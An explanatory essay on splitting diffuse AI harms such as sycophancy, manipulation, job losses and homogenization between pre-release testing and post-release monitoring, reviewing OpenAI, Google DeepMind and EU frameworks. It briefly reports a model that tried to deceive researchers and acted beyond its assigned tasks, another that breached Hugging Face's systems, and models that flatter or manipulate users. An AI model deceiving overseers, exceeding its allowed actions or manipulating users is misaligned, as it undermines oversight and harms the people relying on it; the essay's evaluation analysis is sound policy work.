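# Dividing diffuse AI harms between tests before release and monitoring after it

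## Diffuse harms and the two places to look for them

A company that has trained an AI model has to decide which possible harms to test for before release and which to monitor for afterward. The choice is fairly easy for some harms. For example, a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The builder has to get through several difficult steps, and if the model can't help with a step he can't manage alone, that step is a bottleneck and he is stuck. Evaluators can look for such a bottleneck before release by having experts push the model as hard as they can. If the model still fails at that step, the danger from this particular model is small.

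A diffuse harm consists of many small effects, spread over many people or a long time, with no single event that a safeguard could block. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and contains nothing prohibited. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may keep endorsing the same story and learn which explanations the user likes. A reviewer who saw only one of the answers would probably approve it. The case is an illustration and not a finding, and the paper also notes that repeated use can teach or comfort people.

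Harms like this are hard to study. Unlike a dangerous answer, a slow loss of confidence in one's friends doesn't leave a text that someone can copy and inspect. Cause is also hard to establish. A person who grows lonelier while using a chatbot may be lonelier because of it, may be using it because they are lonely, or both. Researchers also have to choose what to measure, for how long and against what baseline. SCAI's *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, a discussion paper from the Singapore Conference on AI, calls such effects "creeping harms" and gives a gradual increase in loneliness as an example.

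### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Weapons tests mostly measure capability, which is what a model can do when someone pushes it. Diffuse harms depend more on propensity, which is how often a model does something in ordinary conditions. A model can be capable of something it rarely does. For example, a good language model will write a gushing speech in praise of a bad poem if asked, so it can flatter. But if someone shows it the same poem and asks whether it is ready for a magazine, it may say that the third verse doesn't scan. If it nearly always answers like that, its propensity to flatter is low.

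A low capability score is reassuring on its own when a harm has a bottleneck, but capability scores are close to useless for flattery because nearly any fluent model can flatter.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference mathematically. They start from a standard formula in exam design, where the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance rises with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. More ability never lowers the chance of success, but too little or too much of a propensity can. So they give each task a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and make the chance of success proportional to σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)), where θ is now the strength of the propensity. The first factor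 shrinks when the model has too little of the propensity and the second when it has too much, so the chance of success is highest between the two limits.

One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A model that is too cautious takes the certain $10, and one that is too willing to take risks takes the chance at $500. Only a model between these extremes takes the chance at $30, which pays the most on average.

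Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users against the evidence or their interests, looks like a propensity of this kind. A tester can't just count how often a model agrees and treat less agreement as better, because a model that never agreed would contradict users who are right. The tester first has to know what the evidence supports.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to move six families of models up and down four scales, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer beyond their knowledge. The tendency they estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), supplies material for measuring further propensities. The original results are decent evidence that propensities can be measured, but weaker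 evidence about the tendencies models show without such prompts. Sycophancy was not among the four scales.

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows more clearly how much a model's instructions matter. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had people discuss public policy with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model and counted replies that contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. When the researchers told the model to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it a hidden goal of persuading the person, but no instruction to use the cues, the share was 8.8%. The second figure is closer to a measure of the model's propensity to manipulate, but it still doesn't reflect ordinary use, where the model usually has no hidden goal.

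### Tests, gates and monitoring

A pre-release test is any measurement of a model made before the public can use it, and developers run most of these tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes targeted evaluations, which probe for one known fault; red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to provoke bad behaviour; and a newer method, deployment simulation. In deployment simulation, OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. It then counts the bad replies to estimate how often the new model will misbehave in use.

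Outsiders have a harder time because the conversations are private. But OpenAI has tried the same procedure on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, and anyone could repeat that analysis.

All these methods measure replies. Deployment simulation regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it cannot track a user over a month of advice. Experiments with human participants, like the one at Google DeepMind, go a little further by also recording whether people change their minds or part with money after a session.

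A release gate is a rule that bars the release of a model unless a test result is acceptable. The developer usually controls the gate. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns, according to an update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). Governments have begun to take on this role too. Tech Brew describes a US review of new models that is officially voluntary but seems less so in practice.

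Developers can block a release after pre-release tests because of a model's propensities, even without evidence that it could do something like build a weapon. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped a planned release after internal testing because the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks.

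Companies designed most of their published rules with catastrophes in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines twelve companies' plans for managing catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves the term "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Harmful manipulation is a partial exception, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes it among the risks the company assesses, along with cyberattacks and loss of control.

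Post-release monitoring means collecting evidence on a model's behaviour, use or effects once people use it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on the subject in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), argues that monitoring is necessary because controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and because a model may answer the same question differently on different days. It sorts monitoring into six categories, from whether the system still works to whether it promotes "human flourishing".

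Monitoring can measure a chatbot's replies, how people use it, and the outcomes for those people. If people consult a chatbot about their relationships, for example, the developer can see in its own records whether it repeatedly endorses whatever they say and whether they ask for advice more often. To learn whether they have become less satisfied with human company, someone has to ask them. Li and colleagues insist on keeping these measures separate, and they are right to, because a rise in use might mean dependence or just a better product.

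Outcomes for a whole society are even harder to see in a developer's records. Rao and colleagues exclude economic trends and societal indicators to keep their work manageable, so tracking job losses requires broader monitoring, using labour statistics and surveys run by statistical agencies and academics. Incident databases don't fill the gap. The report includes a question from earlier work on incident reporting about how a log could capture harm "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level".

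Some of this work has to start before release. SCAI recommends taking a baseline before deployment and then measuring any increase in harm afterward. Without the baseline, a later survey of loneliness can't show whether it has increased.

### Four harms and where each becomes visible

Sycophancy is the easiest of the four running examples to catch in a single reply. If a user states something false and the model agrees, a grader who knows the facts can mark the answer wrong. But much of the worry is about long relationships. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) separates harms that occur in one exchange from those that need several exchanges and those that take much longer. It puts sycophantic reinforcement of harmful behaviour in the middle group, where a reviewer may be unable to flag any single output as wrong. Sycophancy can therefore appear in a single reply or across several exchanges, and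 a test of single replies may reveal little about the sycophancy that develops across exchanges.

Harmful manipulation means changing people's beliefs or behaviour in a way that harms them, by exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. Crude forms are visible in a single reply, such as when a model invents a deadline to hurry a buyer. Subtler forms depend on what the user said earlier. If a user confides a fear in March and the assistant uses it in June to steer a purchase, the June message may look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the March one. Akbulut and colleagues separate the harm in the process, which exists whenever a model tries to bypass someone's reasoning, from the harm in the outcome, which depends on whether the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. Researchers can find the process harm in the transcript, but to measure the outcome harm they need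 information about what happened to the person.

Job losses don't show in a model's replies. A model that drafts contracts well gives its users what they asked for, and the loss falls on a junior lawyer whom a firm never hires and who may never have used the model. Improving the replies may even make this harm worse. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI's effects by model, system and society, and places the displacement of workers at the level of society.

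Homogenization is a fall in the variety of opinions, ideas or styles across a population. It can also come from good answers. If a million students ask for an essay topic and most get the same sensible suggestion, no student has a complaint, but the essays become more alike. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) includes the dominance of one or a few models among what it calls diffusion effects, and warns that wide deployment can produce collective effects that nobody can predict from a model alone. A tester can ask a model the same question a thousand times and see how similar the answers are, but whether people converge also depends on how many of them use the model and what else they read.

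### Small rates at large scale

For sycophancy and manipulation, where bad replies exist and someone can count them, the size of the audience changes what a small rate means. Take a fault that appears in 30 of every 100,000 replies, or 0.03%, and assume that the model writes a billion replies a day. The billion is an assumption and not a count of anyone's traffic. It is a plausible one, given that OpenAI has more than a billion active users according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Then:

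1,000,000,000 × 30 / 100,000 = 300,000 bad replies a day

That comes to roughly 110 million a year, from a model that behaves well 99.97% of the time.

A fault this rare is also easy to miss. A tester who tries 1,000 ordinary prompts will see no bad reply about three times out of four, and needs around 10,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Replaying real conversations in bulk helps a good deal, but OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure faults rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion replies a day, a fault at that rate would still occur 5,000 times daily.

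The 300,000 figure counts replies, not injured people. Most of those replies may do nothing, and the harm depends a lot on who receives them. Suppose a billion users get one reply each per day. If the bad replies are spread at random, a given user gets one about every nine years, which hardly seems harmful. If they all go to the same million users, perhaps those who most often ask for reassurance, each of them gets one about every third day. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so a test that reports only the average would give the same result for each.

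Measuring a rate also changes nothing by itself. If a developer finds 30 bad replies per 100,000 and no rule sets a maximum rate, the developer can release the model anyway. Monitoring also changes nothing by itself if nobody has the power to act on the results. Information can still be useful. Raman and colleagues note that published audits have sometimes led companies to change their systems, though they call information-gathering "no guarantee of accountability". One participant in the US workshops asked, about whatever monitoring might find, "who can act on it?" For sycophancy, the developer can retrain the model or withdraw it. For job losses, the answer is much less clear, because the statisticians who might see the change have no control over the model, and the developer has no single fault to fix.

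## The view that only severe and measurable harms should hold up a release

If a measurement changes nothing without a rule for acting on it, a developer could write strict rules for only the worst harms. OpenAI published the clearest rule of this kind in April 2025, in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*. The company tests its most advanced models for a short list of dangerous capabilities and promises not to release a model that has one of them until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. It handles other harms through measures such as usage rules and monitoring after release.

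### What gets onto OpenAI's list

OpenAI calls the capabilities on the list Tracked Categories. A capability belongs there only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the capability whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the framework's bar of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
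4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at least not on that scale, at that cost or with that little skill.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: either people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

A model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen meets all five criteria. The path to mass death is clear, and testers can check the model's help at each step. The novice could not have made the pathogen in 2021, and nobody can reverse the deaths.

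The list has three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model.

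OpenAI first runs automated evaluations on every covered model. If a score passes a level set in advance, or if the result is unclear, the company can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by expert testers. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board can ask for information and review the decision.

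Version 2 still seems to be in force. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised changes to the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it. But no version 3 appears to have followed, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from mid-November, still has the same three categories.

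### How persuasion left the list

Version 1 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a separate category for persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Critical threshold for that category, which a model would reach if its content could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their natural interest. He notes that under version 1, OpenAI could not release a model while its risk remained high, or continue training one while its risk remained critical.

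According to its change log for version 2, OpenAI introduced the five criteria, removed persuasion, and created Research Categories for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities there, but not persuasion.

The log lists the removal without reasons, but OpenAI gives two in the main text. It believes that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and it says that persuasion risks don't fit the framework's criteria, though it doesn't specify which criterion they fail.

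OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI adds that it supports technical standards and state laws for showing where content came from, and that it continues to study how its models persuade people and affect their emotional well-being.

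Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion risk before release and would instead monitor how people used them afterward. This approach works best against users with bad intentions. A ban on campaigning gives OpenAI grounds to close a political consultant's account, and an investigation may uncover a network of fake personas. Neither helps much when a model flatters a lonely person, because nobody has broken a usage rule. Of the three substitutes, only the Model Spec deals directly with what the model does unprompted, and OpenAI would still need to test whether the model follows it.

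The change log is also incomplete, as Mowshowitz warns. Its twelve items leave out at least two changes. Mowshowitz points out that version 2 drops version 1's category for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. Goldman and Kahn report that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose.

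OpenAI brought back harmful manipulation as a risk category in May 2026, in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The framework also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. However, it does not make release depend on manipulation tests. OpenAI describes tiers of increasing danger for the other risks, but for manipulation it gives only a short note, which calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than evaluations before it. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious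 risks.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind announced that it was adding harmful manipulation to its Critical Capability Levels (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). These are levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took countermeasures.

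Google kept the level in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. A model reaches this level if its manipulative abilities would let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale".

A slightly lower alert threshold gives the company early warning. Once a model reaches the level itself, Google develops safeguards, which may include more safety training, monitoring and identity checks on users, and tests how well they hold up. It then assesses the remaining risk and supports the assessment with a safety case, an argument for why that risk is acceptable that colleagues or outsiders could examine. Google can release the model to the public only after an internal governance body agrees. It also recommends Security Level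 2+ for the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy. This level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

Google has a rule for holding up a release over manipulation, but it is hard to tell what would trigger it. The company labels its manipulation level exploratory and doesn't say which contexts count as high-stakes or how much harm is severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises the company for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 3.1 of the framework also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe, though none for manipulation.

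Google recognises that manipulation tends to work slowly. It cites the "lower velocity of harm scenarios", along with society's ability to defend itself, as a reason not to demand more expensive security for model weights, but it still requires a review before release. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, a slow harm can hold up a release only if it is also irremediable.

Some other developers have not followed OpenAI. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind has started building the tests that such a threshold needs, and a representative told Axios that the new tests involve human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

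Despite this disagreement, OpenAI and Google both base their thresholds on capability. Such thresholds work for propaganda campaigns, because a campaigner will push the model as hard as necessary. They work badly for sycophancy, because nearly every model is capable of it and the concern is how prone a model is to it. Google DeepMind (2026) measures both the propensity to manipulate and the effect on people, but the company's threshold refers only to capability.

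Google does consider propensities when it assesses whether a model might undermine human control, and OpenAI includes the propensity to deceive in one of its Research Categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a long chapter of alignment tests, including tests of whether the model deceives users, separate from its chapter on the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI reportedly cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after a model tried to deceive researchers, which suggests that results like these can stop a release too. So in practice, OpenAI seems to hold models back for reasons outside its five criteria.

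### The four harms against the five criteria

OpenAI has not published a conclusion about sycophancy, job losses or homogenization, and for persuasion it has published only the conclusion. The table applies OpenAI's definitions to the four running examples.

| Harm | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Yes | No, as a capability | Possibly | Probably | Probably not |
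| Harmful manipulation | Yes | Partly | Possibly | Probably | Disputed |
| Job losses | Yes | No | Possibly | Probably | Probably not |
| Homogenization | Doubtful | No | No | Probably | Unclear |

Plausibility is a problem only for homogenization. It is hard to see how the slow loss of variety in essays and opinions could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Millions of investors could conceivably lose that much money if they all got the same advice from the same model and sold on the same morning, but that would be a market crash, with a date and an obvious event to investigate.

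Requiring harms to be severe excludes fewer diffuse harms than one might expect, because OpenAI's definition sets no time limit and doesn't require the damage to come from one event. Suppose a model has a billion users and its flattery leads one in 500,000 of them to a grave injury, for example by encouraging someone to stop taking a medicine. Those 2,000 injuries would be enough to meet the definition. Nobody has shown that the rate is anywhere near this high, but an experiment with a few thousand participants couldn't rule it out.

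Job losses could meet the money threshold. If two million people each lost $60,000 a year in wages for two years, then:

2,000,000 × $60,000 × 2 = $240 billion

It is unclear whether this would count as economic damage, since employers and customers would save some of the same money. A model that swung an election through manipulation might do enormous harm without killing anyone or causing a measurable financial loss. Homogenization falls outside the definition most clearly, because its main harm is to narrow the range of ideas people encounter.

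The measurability criterion excludes job losses even if the financial harm is large enough to count as severe. A test can show how well a model drafts contracts, but a law firm that buys the model might dismiss its junior lawyers, take on more clients with the same staff or barely use it. The same score is therefore compatible with very different numbers of lost jobs. For homogenization, a test can measure how similar a model's answers are, but this doesn't show how similar the people who read them will become. Sycophancy is measurable in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI asks for a capability test, which is nearly useless for sycophancy. Manipulation comes closest to meeting the criterion because researchers can measure whether a model changes people's minds in an experiment, but it is hard to show that the results track harm outside the experiment.

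The requirement that a harm be new does little to distinguish the four harms, because flatterers, propagandists, labour-saving machines and standard textbooks all existed before 2021. But OpenAI's wording also covers scale and cost, and no tool available in 2021 could flatter a billion people individually for a few dollars a month each.

The fifth criterion requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. A diffuse harm has no single moment at which it happens, so it can qualify only by being irremediable. A developer can retrain a sycophantic model, and a government can support people who lose their jobs, though neither repairs all the damage. Whether manipulation can be remedied depends on whether people who have been misled can still recognise it and change course. This criterion probably kept persuasion off the list. Mowshowitz could find no other technical explanation for the removal.

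OpenAI does not always require proof that a harm is irremediable. It put AI self-improvement on the list because faster AI progress poses a "potentially irremediable" risk, with consequences that are hard to predict. By that standard, reasonable doubt about whether society could recover from large-scale manipulation might be enough to put manipulation on the list too.

### Why the list might need to be short

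Adding more harms to a release gate can make it weaker. Suppose a developer has 40 tests that can each stop a release, and each wrongly fails an acceptable model 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

If each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with three tests and 87% with 40. With 40 tests, managers would have to overrule a failed test before almost every release, and they would soon get used to doing so. They could then overrule a real warning about a biological weapon too. The developer could loosen every threshold to avoid this, but the tests would then miss more real problems.

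Serious testing is also expensive. A deep dive can require weeks of laboratory work by biologists, and safeguards continue to cost money after the tests end. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced for its strongest models in 2026 uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI could hardly do something similar for every harm a critic might name. It defends its high bar in these terms, saying it wants the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size.

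An AI safety researcher who does not work for OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that he thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service, because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more ambivalent than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Their article also mentions research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A rule that blocked the release of every highly persuasive model would block that one too. Help with making a nerve agent has almost no legitimate uses, so a rule that blocked models for their weapons capability would prevent fewer good uses.

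There is also some evidence that a short list can force a company to act. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. By August 18, OpenAI had paused one type of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

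OpenAI paused partly because another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, so the pause is not a clean test of the framework. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, yet its September post on Astra still referred readers to the 2025 version. Even so, it is hard to imagine a company stopping expensive training because a model had become slightly more flattering.

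### What the critics object to

Mowshowitz accepts part of the reasoning behind the fifth criterion, agreeing that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out. But he argues that people may not always be able to deal with persuasion this way. A society can reverse a harm only if enough people see it and want to reverse it, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them not to. It could also convince its own testers that it wasn't especially persuasive. He therefore wants developers to track persuasive ability long before it becomes dangerous.

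This is a good argument about very persuasive models, and it holds even if current models are nowhere near that persuasive. It applies less well to job losses, since laid-off lawyers know they have lost their jobs. A milder form of the argument may apply to sycophancy. Users who enjoy constant agreement might resist when a developer tries to take it away, so the fault could be hard to remove even if the technical fix is easy.

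Several of the researchers quoted by Goldman and Kahn also objected. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, said OpenAI's decision ignored context, because persuasion could be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. Any rule based on total harm across a population has this weakness, because a model that doesn't sway most adults can still do serious damage to a small group, and the total may never reach the threshold.

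Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. He wondered whether OpenAI's motive was simply revenue, but offered no evidence for this. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe read the change as a move toward treating persuasion as a matter for society, regulators and usage rules, and noted that AI's persuasive power in politics was still contested.

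Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks just as their systems approach them. OpenAI can reply that it applied general criteria, but it published those criteria in the same document that removed persuasion, so an outsider can't tell whether the criteria led to the removal or the company chose them with the removal in mind. Mowshowitz had criticised the fifth criterion when Meta proposed it, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its own.

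The critics have a stronger case against the decision to stop tracking persuasion than against the decision to remove its gate. The arguments for a short list are all about what should be able to stop a release. They don't show that a developer should stop measuring everything else, and OpenAI already had Research Categories for capabilities it wanted to study without letting them stop a release. For these, it commits to working out how the harm could happen, improving the tests and publishing summaries where it can. It made nuclear capabilities a Research Category even though, by its own account, nobody can fully study them without access to classified information. Persuasion is much easier to study, so difficulty of measurement can't explain why it was left out.

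## The view that each harm should be tested at the level where it arises

One of OpenAI's reasons for taking persuasion off its list was that many of the challenges need solutions at the level of society. By then, other researchers had built schemes around the level at which a harm arises. They use the level to help decide who should measure a harm and with what methods, not as a reason to stop measuring it.

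### Two levels, then three

Two papers from 2023 set out the idea for generative AI. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) drew on workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. It separates what evaluators can assess in a "base system", a model with no particular application yet, from what they can assess only among people and in society.

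They put seven kinds of impact on the base side: bias and stereotypes; cultural values and sensitive content, such as hate speech; worse performance for some groups of people; privacy; financial costs; environmental costs; and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. On the society side they put five, each with subdivisions:

- Trustworthiness and autonomy: trust in media, overreliance on AI outputs, and people's privacy and sense of self.
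- Inequality, marginalization and violence: the erasure of communities, long-term exclusion, and abusive content.
- Concentration of authority: military use, surveillance, and the spread of one culture's norms to others.
- Labour and creativity: intellectual property, and the economy and job market.
- Ecosystem and environment: widening gaps in resources, and damage to the environment.

Most diffuse harms fall on the society side. For job losses, Solaiman and colleagues suggest looking at unemployment, pay for particular skills and the cost of services. They have no separate category for sycophancy, and they discuss manipulation under overreliance, since someone can exploit a user's trust in a chatbot to steer what the user buys or does.

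The paper acknowledges that the two lists overlap. Privacy is on both because an evaluator can check whether a base model repeats phone numbers from its training data, but how much a leak harms someone depends on their circumstances.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, uses three layers of evaluation. The capability layer covers the model and its parts, including its training data and outputs. "Capability" here is broader than usual because it includes how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary use. The human interaction layer covers what happens to the people who use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment.

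The main example is misinformation. Testing a model can show how often it states falsehoods. Whether readers believe the falsehoods depends on who the readers are and how the application presents the text, so researchers need experiments with people to measure this. Whether the public loses trust in the media also depends on things like fact-checkers and social norms, which neither a model test nor a short experiment captures.

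Weidinger and colleagues took this approach from safety engineering. Engineers used to assess a whole system by checking each component for faults. That method suited hazardous materials in controlled settings, but it works badly when people and software interact freely, because much of the danger comes from the interaction.

The paper also gives AI developers the main responsibility for the capability layer. Companies that build applications are best placed to study human interaction because they can see how people use the product. Governments and other outsiders are often best placed to study systemic impact, which takes specialist knowledge, public data and a long-term perspective. A company that makes both the model and the chatbot has the first two jobs.

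Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and economists can study the effects of a comparable technology before a new model exists. Weidinger and colleagues reject reading the layers as a timetable, with model tests before release and studies of society afterward.

In a follow-up, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published between 2018 and December 2023. Most tested the model in isolation, and few studied human interaction or systemic impact. Even the most studied subject, bias and toxic content, was covered narrowly. Of 95 evaluations on that subject, 23% measured bias by how a model linked two genders with occupations. The review covers only publications in English and is now three years old. Work like Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments on manipulation was scarce in the period it covers.

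### Harms that build up through use

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, focus on the middle layer. They describe "interaction harms", which are gradual changes in a person's behaviour, beliefs or relationships from repeated use. Their example is a student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Every reply passes the usual safety tests, but the student slowly becomes emotionally dependent and starts making decisions differently.

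A single-prompt test would miss this for several reasons. It stops after one reply, but some behaviours, such as a model talking as if it had human desires, sometimes appear only after a few exchanges. It also treats all users as the same, although models can respond differently to different people. Finally, it measures only the text, not its effect on the user.

Population statistics have the opposite problem. A national survey can show that loneliness has risen, but not what chatbots told lonely people or which behaviour a developer should change. Ibrahim and colleagues want evaluators to trace how a feature of the model leads to its behaviour and how that behaviour changes the user, but a national average contains none of these steps.

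To design a test, an evaluator would start with what the user wants and who might get hurt. Someone who asks a model to write a marketing campaign uses it differently from someone who chats with no goal. The evaluator would then measure the effect on the user with questionnaires, such as an established scale of decision regret, and by recording actions, such as whether the user reveals personal information or follows a suggestion to donate money.

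The evaluator also has to decide how to involve people. Controlled experiments are best for establishing cause, but they are expensive and artificial. Logs of real conversations are plentiful, but companies hold most of them, and it is hard to show cause from logs alone. One study partly addressed these problems by combining millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the users. Simulated users are useful where an experiment could hurt someone, as in research on children's attachment to chatbots, but they can make marginalized groups seem more uniform than they are.

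A test in which people only rate single replies is static, so using human participants isn't enough to make a test interactive. A conversation between a model and a simulated user can count as interactive if it runs over many turns and researchers have checked the results against real people.

The paper makes a good case that current tests would miss interaction harms. But it is a proposal with no new experiment, so it doesn't show how common these harms are.

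### How the EU divides the work

The EU has written part of this approach into its rules. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter with a statement from the chairs of the drafting group, who assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

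Before placing a model on the EU market, every signatory must assess four risks:

- The model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contributes to an accident.
- People lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model.
- The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- The model enables harmful manipulation, which here means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

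A signatory to the Code may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, using criteria it writes itself. OpenAI has signed, so it has to assess manipulation before an EU release even though its Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion.

For each of the four risks, signatories must also define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's published Frontier Governance Framework has no such tiers for manipulation. This does not appear to meet the requirement, unless OpenAI gave a fuller version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. It may have, since signatories only have to publish a summary.

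Signatories must identify any other systemic risks themselves. The examples they have to consider include risks to public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and freedom of expression. Sycophancy could count as a risk to mental health, and job losses as a risk to economic security. But a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Sycophancy probably fails the first condition, since much weaker models also flatter people, so a company could leave it out in good faith. Job losses are more likely to meet that condition, because more capable models can do more of people's work.

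The Code includes propensities, such as tendencies to deceive, invent facts or discriminate, among the possible sources of risk. Signatories can test for them before release. But they must define the tiers by capabilities, and may also include propensities. They may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, except for the four mandatory risks. Oddly, this means a company must set a capability threshold for manipulation, even though propensity matters a great deal there. If it chose to add a risk to mental health, it could instead set a maximum rate of flattering replies.

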